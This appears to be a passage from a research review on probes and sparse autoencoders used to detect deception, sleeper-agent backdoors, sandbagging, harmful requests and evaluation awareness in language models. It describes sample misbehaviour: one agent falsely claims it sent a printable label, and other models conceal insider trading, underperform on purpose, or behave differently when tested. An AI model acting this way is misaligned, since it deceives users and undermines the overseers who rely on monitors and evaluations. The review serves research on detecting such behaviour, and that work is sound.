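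Even the fixed dictionary matched an ordinary SAE at predicting a concept from one latent, scoring 0.70 in one comparison. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Picking the best latent with labelled examples reintroduces labels, and a larger dictionary adds capacity at this step, as more hidden units do in an MLP probe. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

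### Comparing SAEs with ordinary probes

A method can fail a random baseline on one score and still be useful, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes trained on SAE latents with the simplest alternative, probes trained on the original activations. They chose conditions in which a ready-made list of concepts ought to help, such as very few labelled examples, incorrect labels, or test data unlike the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to the ordinary methods a researcher could choose from did not consistently improve results. SAEs also looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor labels, but simpler methods did about as well.

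A comparison of this kind changed the research programme of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released a large collection of SAEs in 2024. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team tried to detect harmful requests to a language model. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request missing from its training data. Probes that used a single SAE latent were clearly worse, and those that combined about 20 latents did well on familiar requests but less well on new ones. The team gave basic research on SAEs lower priority but kept them as one tool among others. Nanda, who led the team, also worked on SAEBench and on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

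Defenders of SAEs reply that these tests use the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, accept that an ordinary probe is usually better when the researcher already has labelled examples of a concept. But nobody can label examples of a concept they have not thought of. An SAE can suggest candidates, such as features of headlines that attract more readers, and the researcher can then test each one on new data. A false suggestion does little harm if it is tested this way, but a missed concept is harder to notice. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the directions that most SAEs missed were the rare ones.

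## Probes as detectors of deception, 2024–2026

An ordinary probe is hard to beat when a researcher has labelled examples of a concept and only wants to find more of them. In 2024, AI safety researchers used such probes to catch language models that deceive their users. The probes could flag deception without explaining anything about the network.

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), an early test by Anthropic researchers, used models that the company had trained to misbehave. These "sleeper agents" wrote sound code when the year in the prompt was 2023, but added security holes when it was 2024. The researchers wanted to tell from the prompt alone whether a model was about to misbehave, without using any examples of the misbehaviour or its trigger.

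They started with two short texts in which a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They took the model's activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The resulting contrastive direction works as a probe without further training. It distinguished dangerous prompts from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

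The researchers then tested whether their result could be misleading. The same method found nothing in the original Claude 2 model, which had no sleeper-agent training. But probes built from pairs of answers to questions unrelated to danger, where one answer was obviously false, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions did badly on average, though the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Subtracting the best unrelated pair's AUROC from the original pair's, as Hewitt and Liang did with control tasks, leaves only 0.006. The result is therefore almost no evidence that the direction represents danger or dishonesty in particular.

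The direction still worked as a detector, because the difference between safe and dangerous prompts was so large in these models that many directions picked it up. Suppose that the average activations of the two groups are a distance *D* apart, and that individual prompts vary around those averages by a standard deviation σ in every direction. If *c* is the cosine of the angle between the probe's direction and the line joining the averages, then

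AUROC = Φ(*cD* / √2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *D* = 20σ, a direction with a cosine of only 0.2 has an AUROC of 0.998. With *D* = 2σ, the same direction has an AUROC of 0.61. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the training that planted the misbehaviour had also made the difference unusually large. They left open whether a model that became deceptive by itself would be as easy to catch.

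### Does a detector have to read something the network uses?

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) advises researchers to use probes only to generate hypotheses when they want to explain a network. For a detector, however, any reliable sign of deception should be enough, even if it does not cause the deception.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of this claim, although it had a different purpose. Nine language models carried out everyday tasks in simulated applications, such as email and online shopping, under pressures that might prompt them to mislead the user. One agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable, so it wrote a text file under the original filename, sent that, and told the user it had sent the printable label. An AI judge compared the agents' reports with records of what they had done.

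Zhang and colleagues then ran the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a logistic regression probe on its activations. On transcripts from Gemini agents, the probe separated those with false claims from the others with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe had no access to the activations of the models that made the claims, so it cannot have detected a feature that those models used. It may have detected something that GLM uses to follow a transcript, but that would not explain how the agents came to mislead anyone.

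Newer editing experiments also found, as amnesic probing had, that information a probe can read does not necessarily affect a model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a truth probe down into sparse autoencoder features. The features most closely aligned with the probe differed from those that mattered most to the model's output, and removing features that only the probe relied on mainly changed the probe's score. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), removing the directions of two probes that scored 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on how often models changed their answers. Removing the direction of a third, which scored 0.778, reduced such changes by 4.8 percentage points. The weakest probe had still beaten a baseline with shuffled labels, so a statistically significant score did not establish that a probe's direction influenced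 the model's answers. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned AI, concludes that a failed attempt to steer a model with a feature weakens claims about mechanism but does not show that the feature is useless for detection.

A detector can therefore work without a causal link to the deceiving model, but this limits it in two ways. GLM received only the transcript, so its probe was in effect another way of reading text. If a lie leaves no trace in the text, a detector has to find a sign of it inside the lying model. A sign that plays no part in producing the lie may also disappear in a new situation while the lying continues.

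The objection to powerful probes also matters somewhat less for detection. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether the network or the probe had learned the task, but a detector is useful in either case if it works on new transcripts. A more complex probe can still overfit its training data more easily. Trying many probes carries a similar risk because one of them may do well by luck, as the best of 1,000 random directions did.

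Other critiques become more serious when researchers use probes to detect deception. A probe that tracks a property other than deception will miss lies or flag honest models when the two no longer coincide, which is most likely on text unlike the training data. Even a perfect probe may be unnecessary if another model can find the same lies by reading the transcript.

### The first realistic tests

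In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested whether linear probes could detect deception in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained logistic regression probes on two simple datasets. One consisted of responses to short role-playing scenarios. The other, following the design of Zou and colleagues, paired instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive.

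*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the second dataset, explains how such pairs work. The model receives an instruction such as "Pretend you are a deceptive person making statements about the world", followed by a factual statement that the researchers insert as its response. The same statement appears after an instruction to be honest, and the probe learns to tell which instruction preceded it. The probe does not receive the last five tokens of the statement, so it sees "The blue whale is the" but not whether the next word is "largest" or "smallest". Because it cannot tell whether the statement is true, it has to rely on how the instruction changed the activations.

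Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then applied their probes to harder cases, in which Llama wrote its own responses. In one it concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on safety evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. Across their test datasets, the probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. When they set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

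The AUROC compares lies with honest responses in the same kinds of scenario, but the 1% false-positive rate was measured on ordinary chat. The probe fired far less on that chat than on honest responses in scenarios about deception, so the researchers suspected it was partly detecting the topic of deception. Its false-positive rate on honest responses in situations that invite deception may therefore be well above 1%.

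Even if the false-positive rate really were 1%, it would be high for a monitor that reads all of a model's responses. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, then 100,000 responses include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch 95 to 99 of these but also flag 999 honest responses, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct.

As a text-only baseline, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the transcripts and asked whether Llama had responded deceptively. GPT-4o did about as well as the probe, although they had spent more effort improving the probe. Asking Llama a follow-up question after its response and probing the activations at that point worked very well. Probes on sparse autoencoder latents and the sleeper-agent method worked less well.

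They considered probes promising for future monitoring, but wrote that "current performance is insufficient as a robust defence against deception". They also acknowledged, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out, that the deception in their datasets was visible in the transcripts or in the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Their study was good evidence that a simple probe trained on short factual statements can detect deception in elaborate scenarios, but it could not show that probes catch lies a careful reader would miss.

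### What an instruction to lie teaches a probe

The training labels in the paired dataset record which instruction the model received, which may differ from whether it lied. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calculated how often the two agree when half of the examples have each instruction and lying is possible in all of them. If the model lies at a rate of *d*_h when told to be honest and *d*_d when told to deceive, then

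agreement = ½[(1 − *d*_h) + *d*_d]

If a model lies 5% of the time under the first instruction and 60% of the time under the second, 22.5% of the labels would be wrong about whether it lied.

In a control experiment, Jayabahu also instructed models to be honest or deceptive about a secret number, then inserted responses that did not mention the number and so could not be lies about it. Probes could still distinguish the two instructions. When a model wrote its own responses after a deceptive instruction, the probes did not consistently rank lies above other responses. Only two of five instruction wordings left enough examples to test, and the AUROCs for whether the model had obeyed were 0.607 and 0.080.

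This control resembles that of Hewitt and Liang, whom Jayabahu cites. In both, the researcher removes the property of interest and then gives the probe its usual task. But the shortcut this control exposes is in the training data, so a simpler probe would not have avoided it.

Jayabahu's main experiment showed how a probe that learns the wrong label can rank conversations backwards. The prompt gave the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model was supposed to reveal to an ally but reverse for a rival. The true bit and the required answer therefore always match with allies and always differ with rivals. A probe trained only on ally conversations could have learned either one. If it learned the required answer, it will rank rival conversations exactly backwards when used as a truth detector, and its AUROCs for the two labels on those conversations must add up to 1.

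He used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, truth probes trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. Probes trained on both kinds scored 1.000, so a linear probe could still recover the truth perfectly. Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that the model had stopped representing it. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had failed on negated statements for the same kind of reason.

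The remedy is hard to apply outside a laboratory because it requires labelled examples of the model lying, which developers will not have if nobody has caught their model lying. The second group of probes also had about twice as many training examples. The prompt stated the bit, so these probes may have read a stored copy of it. In a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe trained on both groups again reached 1.000, but only in deeper layers and on a model that lied less reliably.

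The experiment also provides evidence on whether a detector must read something the model uses. Adding the perfect probe's direction to Gemma's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was larger than a typical activation. This changed more answers in another model, so the result may depend on the model.

Natarajan and colleagues measured how much the wording of the paired instructions affects probe performance. They trained 2,000 probes on a Gemma model, varying the instructions, factual statements, layers and ways of choosing tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of factual statements and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the instructions explained 71.0%.

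These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. They tried only three layers, for instance, so the layer might matter more in a wider search. But every probe at a given layer received the same activations from the test conversations, so most of the variation came from what the probes had learned. This makes it hard to treat any single score as a measurement of the model.

The default instructions from the 2025 study gave an average AUROC of 0.689 on ten deception datasets. On one set of questions from MASK, a benchmark in which models are pressed to say things they do not believe, the AUROC was 0.374. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised that to 0.697. Choosing the best of 23 specialised instruction pairs for each dataset gave an average of 0.797, but the researchers chose them after seeing the test scores, so some of the gain may be luck. Tests on artificial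 data suggested that researchers can often pick a suitable pair in advance if they know the type of deception. The single pair that did best on separate validation data averaged only 0.721.

When they instead trained a probe on part of a dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A linear probe could thus separate honest from deceptive responses almost perfectly within a dataset, and the difficulty was finding a single direction that worked for all ten.

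### New data and strict thresholds

An independent researcher measured this difficulty in 2026, using three datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that cover role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging. The researcher trained probes on five models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, using one dataset for each probe, and tested every probe on all three datasets. On new examples from the training dataset, each model's probes had an average AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91. Across the 30 tests on a different dataset, the average was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

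Probes trained on role-playing did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. Reversing their scores would have given respectable results, but researchers would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know that. The difference in format may explain part of the failure, since the role-playing data are free conversation and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers. Probes trained and tested on the sandbagging data scored almost perfectly even on the 1-billion-parameter model, so they may have found a shortcut.

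These results do not contradict the original ones. All the responses came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and the smaller models only processed them. The original probes were also trained on paired instructions or role-playing, and the test did not include the paired instructions. The test shows that a probe's score on held-out examples from its own dataset predicts very little about how it will perform on other data.

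A probe with a high AUROC can also have a poor detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. Zhang and colleagues tested their *AgentDecept* probe on just 37 deceptive transcripts. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught only 7 of them (18.9%). It caught 21 (56.8%) at a 2% rate and all 37 at 5%.

A few honest transcripts with very high scores barely lower the AUROC, but they can make a strict threshold miss most deceptive transcripts. Suppose 1.5% of honest transcripts score higher than 80% of the deceptive ones but lower than the rest, and all other honest transcripts score lower than every deceptive one. The AUROC is 1 − 0.015 × 0.8 = 0.988, but a threshold that flags only 1% of honest transcripts catches only 20% of the deceptive ones.

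*AgentDecept* also reports false-alarm rates per turn but detection rates per transcript. The agents took 16 turns on average. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest 16-turn transcripts, and a rate of 5% would flag 56%. False alarms probably cluster in certain transcripts, which would lower these figures. Even so, the threshold that caught every false claim would be impractical for monitoring agents at scale.

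### Comparing probes with readers of the text

The obvious alternative to a deception probe is a language model that monitors the transcript. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim proposed measuring how much such a monitor improves when it also receives the probe's scores. The text-only baseline serves much the same purpose as the random network in the early studies, because both measure how much one can learn without the trained model's computation. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the study also found that the probes often flagged harmless fiction and role-playing.

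In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the strongest results in favour of probes. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that contradicted something earlier in the conversation. They trained probes on these transcripts, then tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary task from a user and secret instructions to do something else as well. After each of the agent's actions, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They ran the probe once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", then took the difference between the two scores to cancel out anything in the context that raises or lowers both.

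The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a collection of agent tasks, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. On BashArena, another collection, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The differences were larger at strict thresholds. At a 1% false-alarm rate, with the largest Qwen3.5 model as the agent, one probe's detection rate for harmful steps was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a text monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. Probes also improved steadily with more training data.

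The comparison favoured the probes in one respect. An agent's activations reflect everything it has read, including the instructions for its secret task, but the text monitors were given neither its system prompt nor its reasoning. The agent's own self-report is a fairer comparison, because the agent had read the same text. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured this self-report by comparing the probabilities that each agent gave to "Yes" and "No" in answer to the follow-up question. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe still detected more harmful steps than the self-report did.

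They also tested whether a probe could detect lies that can't be identified from the text alone. They took two models that gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal. Only one had learned that goal in training, so only its denial was a lie. A probe on the models' activations separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models with different hidden goals, the AUROC was above 0.9 for five, and the lowest was 0.63.

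This is the best evidence that a probe can find lies that do not appear in the text. But in this test the most complex probe did no better than the models' self-reports, which are measured from the probabilities of two words and require no training. The median AUROC was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for the self-reports.

The study also supports worrying less about probe capacity. With Kimi K3 as the agent, two complex probes that combined activations from many tokens and layers had AUROCs of 0.98 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.94 for a simple MLP and 0.89 for a linear probe. For the other large models, the four probes' AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other. The complex probes had more input as well as more capacity, so the comparison does not show which of these helped on Kimi K3. Either way, memorising the training transcripts would not have helped, because the test data differed greatly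 from them.

Text-based detectors can learn the wrong property too. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained classifiers on text embeddings of honest and deceptive responses. The classifiers caught 89% of sandbagging when different models had written the honest and deceptive responses, but only 2% when the same model had written both, because they had learned to recognise which model wrote a response. Researchers who compare probes with text monitors therefore need to test both for shortcuts.

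### Probes in production

By early 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both developed probes for use on real traffic. These were designed to detect harmful requests or content, which a reader can usually recognise from the text, rather than deception. The probes were attractive mainly because they needed little computation. A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, while a text monitor has to process the whole conversation again. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reported results comparable to those of medium-sized language models with about a millionth of the computation. In 2025, Anthropic found that linear probes performed as well as a text classifier that was 2% of the size of the monitored model.

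In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared their probes with older types of probe and with Gemini models prompted to classify the same requests. To check whether the probes were detecting the wrong property, they included harmless questions that resemble requests for help with an attack, such as how a famous security breach happened. The table gives some results in percent. The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

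| Classifier | Weighted error | False alarms on harmless security questions | Missed attacks in very long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04 | 14.09 | 6.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21 | 6.71 | 13.42 |
| Selected new probe | 2.64 | 6.71 | 3.03 |
| Older attention probe | 3.53 | 10.07 | 87.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71 | 25.50 | 55.41 |
| Linear probe | 6.18 | 11.41 | 99.13 |

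The linear probe missed almost every attack in very long prompts because it averaged its scores over all the tokens, so hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens outweighed a short harmful request. The new probe averages scores over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average. It cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. When it passed the 8% of cases it was least certain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either had alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google DeepMind used these findings when it deployed probes in public versions of Gemini.

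Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic trained a linear probe on activations from all layers of a Claude model to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). They compared it with two separate language models, one larger than the other, that they had trained to classify the text. On about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, the probe missed less than the smaller model and almost matched the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

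Combining the probe with the larger text classifier worked better than combining the two text classifiers, even though the text contained the evidence. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's were, which suggests that the probe picked up something the text classifiers missed.

In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe screened all exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sent about 5.5% of them to a text classifier. The combined system would have refused 0.05% of requests and needed about an eighth as much computation as an earlier system with two text classifiers.

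Neither company reports a control task, a random-network baseline or an intervention in its main results. The comparisons with text classifiers and the tests on unfamiliar data are more useful for judging an alarm, because a company could use an equally good alarm even if it came from an untrained network.

That reasoning depends on trustworthy labels. Experts can read a request and decide whether the user is asking for help with an attack, and their labels can reveal a probe's mistakes. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* accepts probes for this kind of task but argues that skipping the study of mechanisms only postpones that work until someone has to validate the probe. Experts cannot label deception by reading the text if the text does not reveal it, and researchers have so far relied mostly on models that they trained or instructed to lie.

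## Probes for evaluation awareness and the choice of prompt, 2025–2026

Developers test language models for deception and dangerous abilities, but the results are informative only if a model behaves the same way in tests as with real users. A model with evaluation awareness detects that it is being tested, and might then hide an ability or behave unusually well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess one leading model for misalignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable.

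Asking a model whether a conversation is a test suggests to the model that it might be one, so researchers looked for the answer in the model's activations instead. They used contrastive directions, as Anthropic had done with its sleeper agent models. By August 2026, a dispute over the results had led to a new version of Hewitt and Liang's control task.

### How to build and score the direction

The method comes from a study of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They wrote about 200 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", each with the options Yes and No labelled A and B. They ran every question through the model twice, once with each answer filled in, and stored the activations at the answer. The direction *v* is the average activation for "yes" minus the average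 for "no", scaled to length 1. "Yes" was option A in half of the questions and B in the other half, so the difference between the letters cancels out.

Nguyen and colleagues then scored 400 other prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as tests and half as ordinary use. A prompt's score is the average of *v*·*h* over its tokens, where *h* is the activations at one token. In layer 23, the scores separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. The comparison with random directions favoured the probe, because they had chosen layer 23 as the best of 80 layers on these same prompts and tested random directions only in that layer.

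They also told the model to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%, and then tried to reverse the drop. Steering with the direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while a sentence telling the model that it was in real use recovered 83%. They suspected that the model did not use what the probe had found when it underperformed.

### Opposite trends with model size

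Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. They scored each model by how far its AUROC was from 0.5 at the best layer, so 0.3 counted as much as 0.7. They reported that the score rises with model size according to a power law, and that this would allow forecasts of larger models' behaviour. They left out the Qwen family, which did not follow the trend, because earlier reports suggested that Qwen models had been trained on some benchmarks.

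Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, restored Qwen to the analysis and tested more sizes within each family. In Gemma 2, the AUROC fell from 0.756 with 2 billion parameters to 0.660 with 9 billion and 0.586 with 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered in larger models. Across all 11 models, the correlation between AUROC and the logarithm of model size was about −0.55, compared with +0.60 in the earlier study. When Manek asked the Gemma 2 models to classify the same prompts themselves, without a probe, accuracy also fell with size, from 77% in the smallest to 51% in the largest.

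Both studies used Nguyen and colleagues' questions unchanged, but they tested different generations of Gemma and Llama. The way researchers present the questions may matter too. *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, a blog post, notes that Nguyen and colleagues and Chaudhary and colleagues both told the model to guess whether a text came from testing or deployment when they built the direction, but only Chaudhary and colleagues also did so when scoring. In the post's own experiments on Gemma 3, adding this instruction when building the direction lowered the AUROC for the 1-billion-parameter model and raised it for the 4-billion-parameter one, so the choice of prompt can change which of two models looks more aware.

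### Thirty-six framings of the same task

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, August 2026) tested how far this problem goes. Noël wrote six paragraphs telling a model that it was in an evaluation and six telling it that it was deployed for ordinary use, and placed each before the same tasks. Pairing every evaluation paragraph with every deployment paragraph gives 36 framings and 36 directions. Only the paragraphs differ, so any difference between the directions must come from them.

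Noël scored the directions on the same 400 prompts, again using the distance from 0.5 at the best layer as the score. The main analysis used four Qwen 2.5 models. The three framings in the table differ only in their deployment paragraph. They share an evaluation paragraph that describes a trial that human supervisors are watching.

| Deployment paragraph | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | Correlation with size |
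|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used only the first paragraph would report that awareness grows with model size, but the third paragraph would give the opposite result. Of the 36 framings, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one.

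A wide range of correlations is unsurprising with only four models. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, every value between −1 and 1 would be equally likely. Noël therefore split the test prompts in half at random and calculated each framing's slope on both halves. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.78, so the slopes mostly reflect the framing and not the particular test prompts. They could still be peculiar to these four models, but the correlations were also positive for some framings and negative for others in two other families, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. They ranged from −0.62 to almost +1 across six sizes of Qwen3, where 67% of the framings gave a positive trend, and from −0.84 to almost +1 across four sizes of OLMo-2, where 83% did. The predominance of positive trends lends some support to Chaudhary and colleagues.

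Directions built from different framings also differed, with an average cosine of 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees. Two built from the same framing but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995.

### How much of the score comes from the model?

To measure this, Noël divided the variance of the scores among its sources. A small example shows how this works. Suppose that two models have these scores under two framings:

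| Model | First framing | Second framing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Large | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The models' averages lie 0.01 either side of the overall average of 0.18, and the framings' averages lie 0.03 either side. If these two effects simply added together, the small model would score 0.18 − 0.01 − 0.03 = 0.14 under the first framing. It scores 0.10, and the difference of 0.04 is the interaction between model and framing. The interaction is the same size in the other three combinations. Squaring the three effects gives 0.0001 for the model, 0.0009 for the framing and 0.0016 for the interaction, which add up to the total variance of 0.0026. The model accounts for about 4% of the variance, the framing for about 35%, and the interaction for the rest.

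The interaction between model and framing is the problem, because it changes which model scores higher. A large framing effect alone would be harmless, since it would raise or lower every model's score equally. More test prompts would make all four scores more precise, but the large model would still win under the first framing and lose under the second.

Noël's calculation adds the test prompts as a third source of variance. The reliability of a comparison between models, using *k* framings and *n* blocks of test prompts, is then

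reliability = *M* / (*M* + *F*/*k* + *I*/*n* + *R*/*kn*)

where *M* is the variance between models, *F* the interaction of model and framing, *I* the interaction of model and test prompts, and *R* what is left over. With only *M* and *F* from the example, one framing gives a reliability of 0.0001/0.0017, or about 0.06, and 16 framings give 0.5.

Differences among the four Qwen 2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance. With one framing, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, and unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541, still below the usual standard of 0.80. If the models differed as much as their published scores do, about nine framings would be enough to reach that standard.

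Published descriptions of the method leave out details such as which layers to include and whether to shorten long prompts. Noël tried 12 versions that fit the descriptions. In an analysis that included the choice of version, that choice explained 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. During the project, a change in a file's line endings also reversed the sign of a main result.

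### A control for a direction nobody trained

A high score may also be weak evidence of awareness because the two halves of the test set look so different. Most of the prompts labelled as tests are multiple-choice questions, while the other half are requests from real users. A classifier that only counted words separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.993. It was trained on labelled prompts from this set, so comparing it with a contrastive direction is unfair, but its result shows that any direction sensitive to format could score well.

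Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, showed that format can mislead a trained probe. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained to tell benchmark questions from user chats, classified 94.5% of user requests as tests after a language model rewrote them as benchmark questions. A second probe, trained on user requests and test prompts in both formats, made this mistake only 7.2% of the time. However, all the user requests came from one collection of chats and all the test prompts from other collections, so the second probe may have learned to recognise the source.

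Hewitt and Liang used random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. A contrastive direction cannot memorise the labels of the prompts that researchers score it on, because it never trains on those prompts. Shuffling the labels would push the AUROC at any one layer towards 0.5 for every direction, so researchers could not use the result to judge how a direction was chosen. They choose the prompts that define the direction rather than the capacity of a probe. Noël therefore describes the earlier work on probes as offering "a discipline this subfield lacks" rather than a method to copy.

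Noël's adaptation moves the random labels one step earlier, to the questions that define the direction. If *a*_i and *b*_i are the activations for the two answers to question *i*, the control direction is

*d* = (1/*n*) Σ *s*_i(*a*_i − *b*_i)

where each *s*_i is +1 or −1 at random. "Yes" minus "no" becomes "no" minus "yes" for about half of the questions, so the direction no longer has a consistent meaning. The model, the questions and the search for the best layer stay the same.

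The flips shrink the original contrast without removing it completely, but they shrink everything else in the average at about the same rate, and AUROC does not depend on a direction's length. The remaining contrast is probably small, since the direction from a single question had a cosine of only 0.138 with the full direction. Random vectors that changed from layer to layer about as gradually as the real directions also gave similar scores, so the remaining contrast is unlikely to explain the result.

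Noël compared the scores of these control directions with Manek's published scores for the four Qwen 2.5 models. Manek's released code contained two prompt formats, and it was unclear which one had produced the published scores, so Noël tried both. The control scores were 70% to 116% of the published ones. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, and the controls averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. No model's score was at least two standard deviations above its control's with both formats, though one model's was with one format and two others' were with the other.

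This control cannot replace the test with many framings, because a direction could outperform the control under every framing and still rank the models differently from one framing to the next.

### What survives of the two studies

When each model is scored at its best layer, larger models have an advantage because they usually have more layers to choose from. Noël estimated this advantage for Chaudhary and colleagues' 15 models and subtracted it, which lowered the correlation between score and model size only from 0.600 to 0.561. This was the one correction Noël could make, because the control with random flips would have required running all 15 models again.

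Noël's results gave less support to Manek's main claim, that the best layer for probing moves from late in the network to early as models grow. When Noël resampled the test prompts, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network, and in one model across 83%. The shift with model size may be real, but the best layer varies too much from one sample of prompts to another to show it.

Noël also attributes the opposite trends in the two studies to framing, noting that both published correlations fall within the range from the 36 framings. This is weak evidence, because that range comes from four models and would contain almost any correlation, and the two studies built their directions from the same questions. The trends more likely differ because the studies used different models or presented the questions differently. Two of the released score files also seem to have layers and prompts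 swapped, and the sign of a published trend depends on whether they do. Noël contacted both groups about this.

The reanalysis has other limits. It has a single author, and the 0.8% figure comes from four models of one family with at most 7 billion parameters. The model's share was higher in Qwen3 (3.2%) and OLMo-2 (13.1%). Noël designed the 36 framings instead of sampling them from real studies. The framings are also paragraphs of instructions, whereas the published work used yes-or-no questions. The study shows that a score from one framing is a poor way to compare models, but it does not test whether models represent being evaluated.

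Neither group appears to have replied directly. The closest to a reply is *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, September 2026), which repeats that awareness "scales predictably" and does not cite Noël. It cites Belinkov for the point that a probe shows only what is decodable, and it adds an intervention. But it builds its directions from the same questions and reports no comparison with random directions. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, the AUROC was never more than 0.12 from 0.5 at any layer, while in Noël's models an arbitrary direction was about 0.10 from 0.5 at a typical layer.

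Heidari and colleagues compared probes with random directions in six models of 7 billion to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts that mentioned either a real user or an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the probes separated benchmark questions from user requests with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, better than random directions did. They also checked whether the probe's score for a prompt predicted how clearly the model's response would mention being tested. The strongest correlation at any layer was below 0.19, and random directions did better in four of the six models. Steering with the probe's direction nevertheless made models mention being tested more often.

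## Language models that describe activations, 2025–2026

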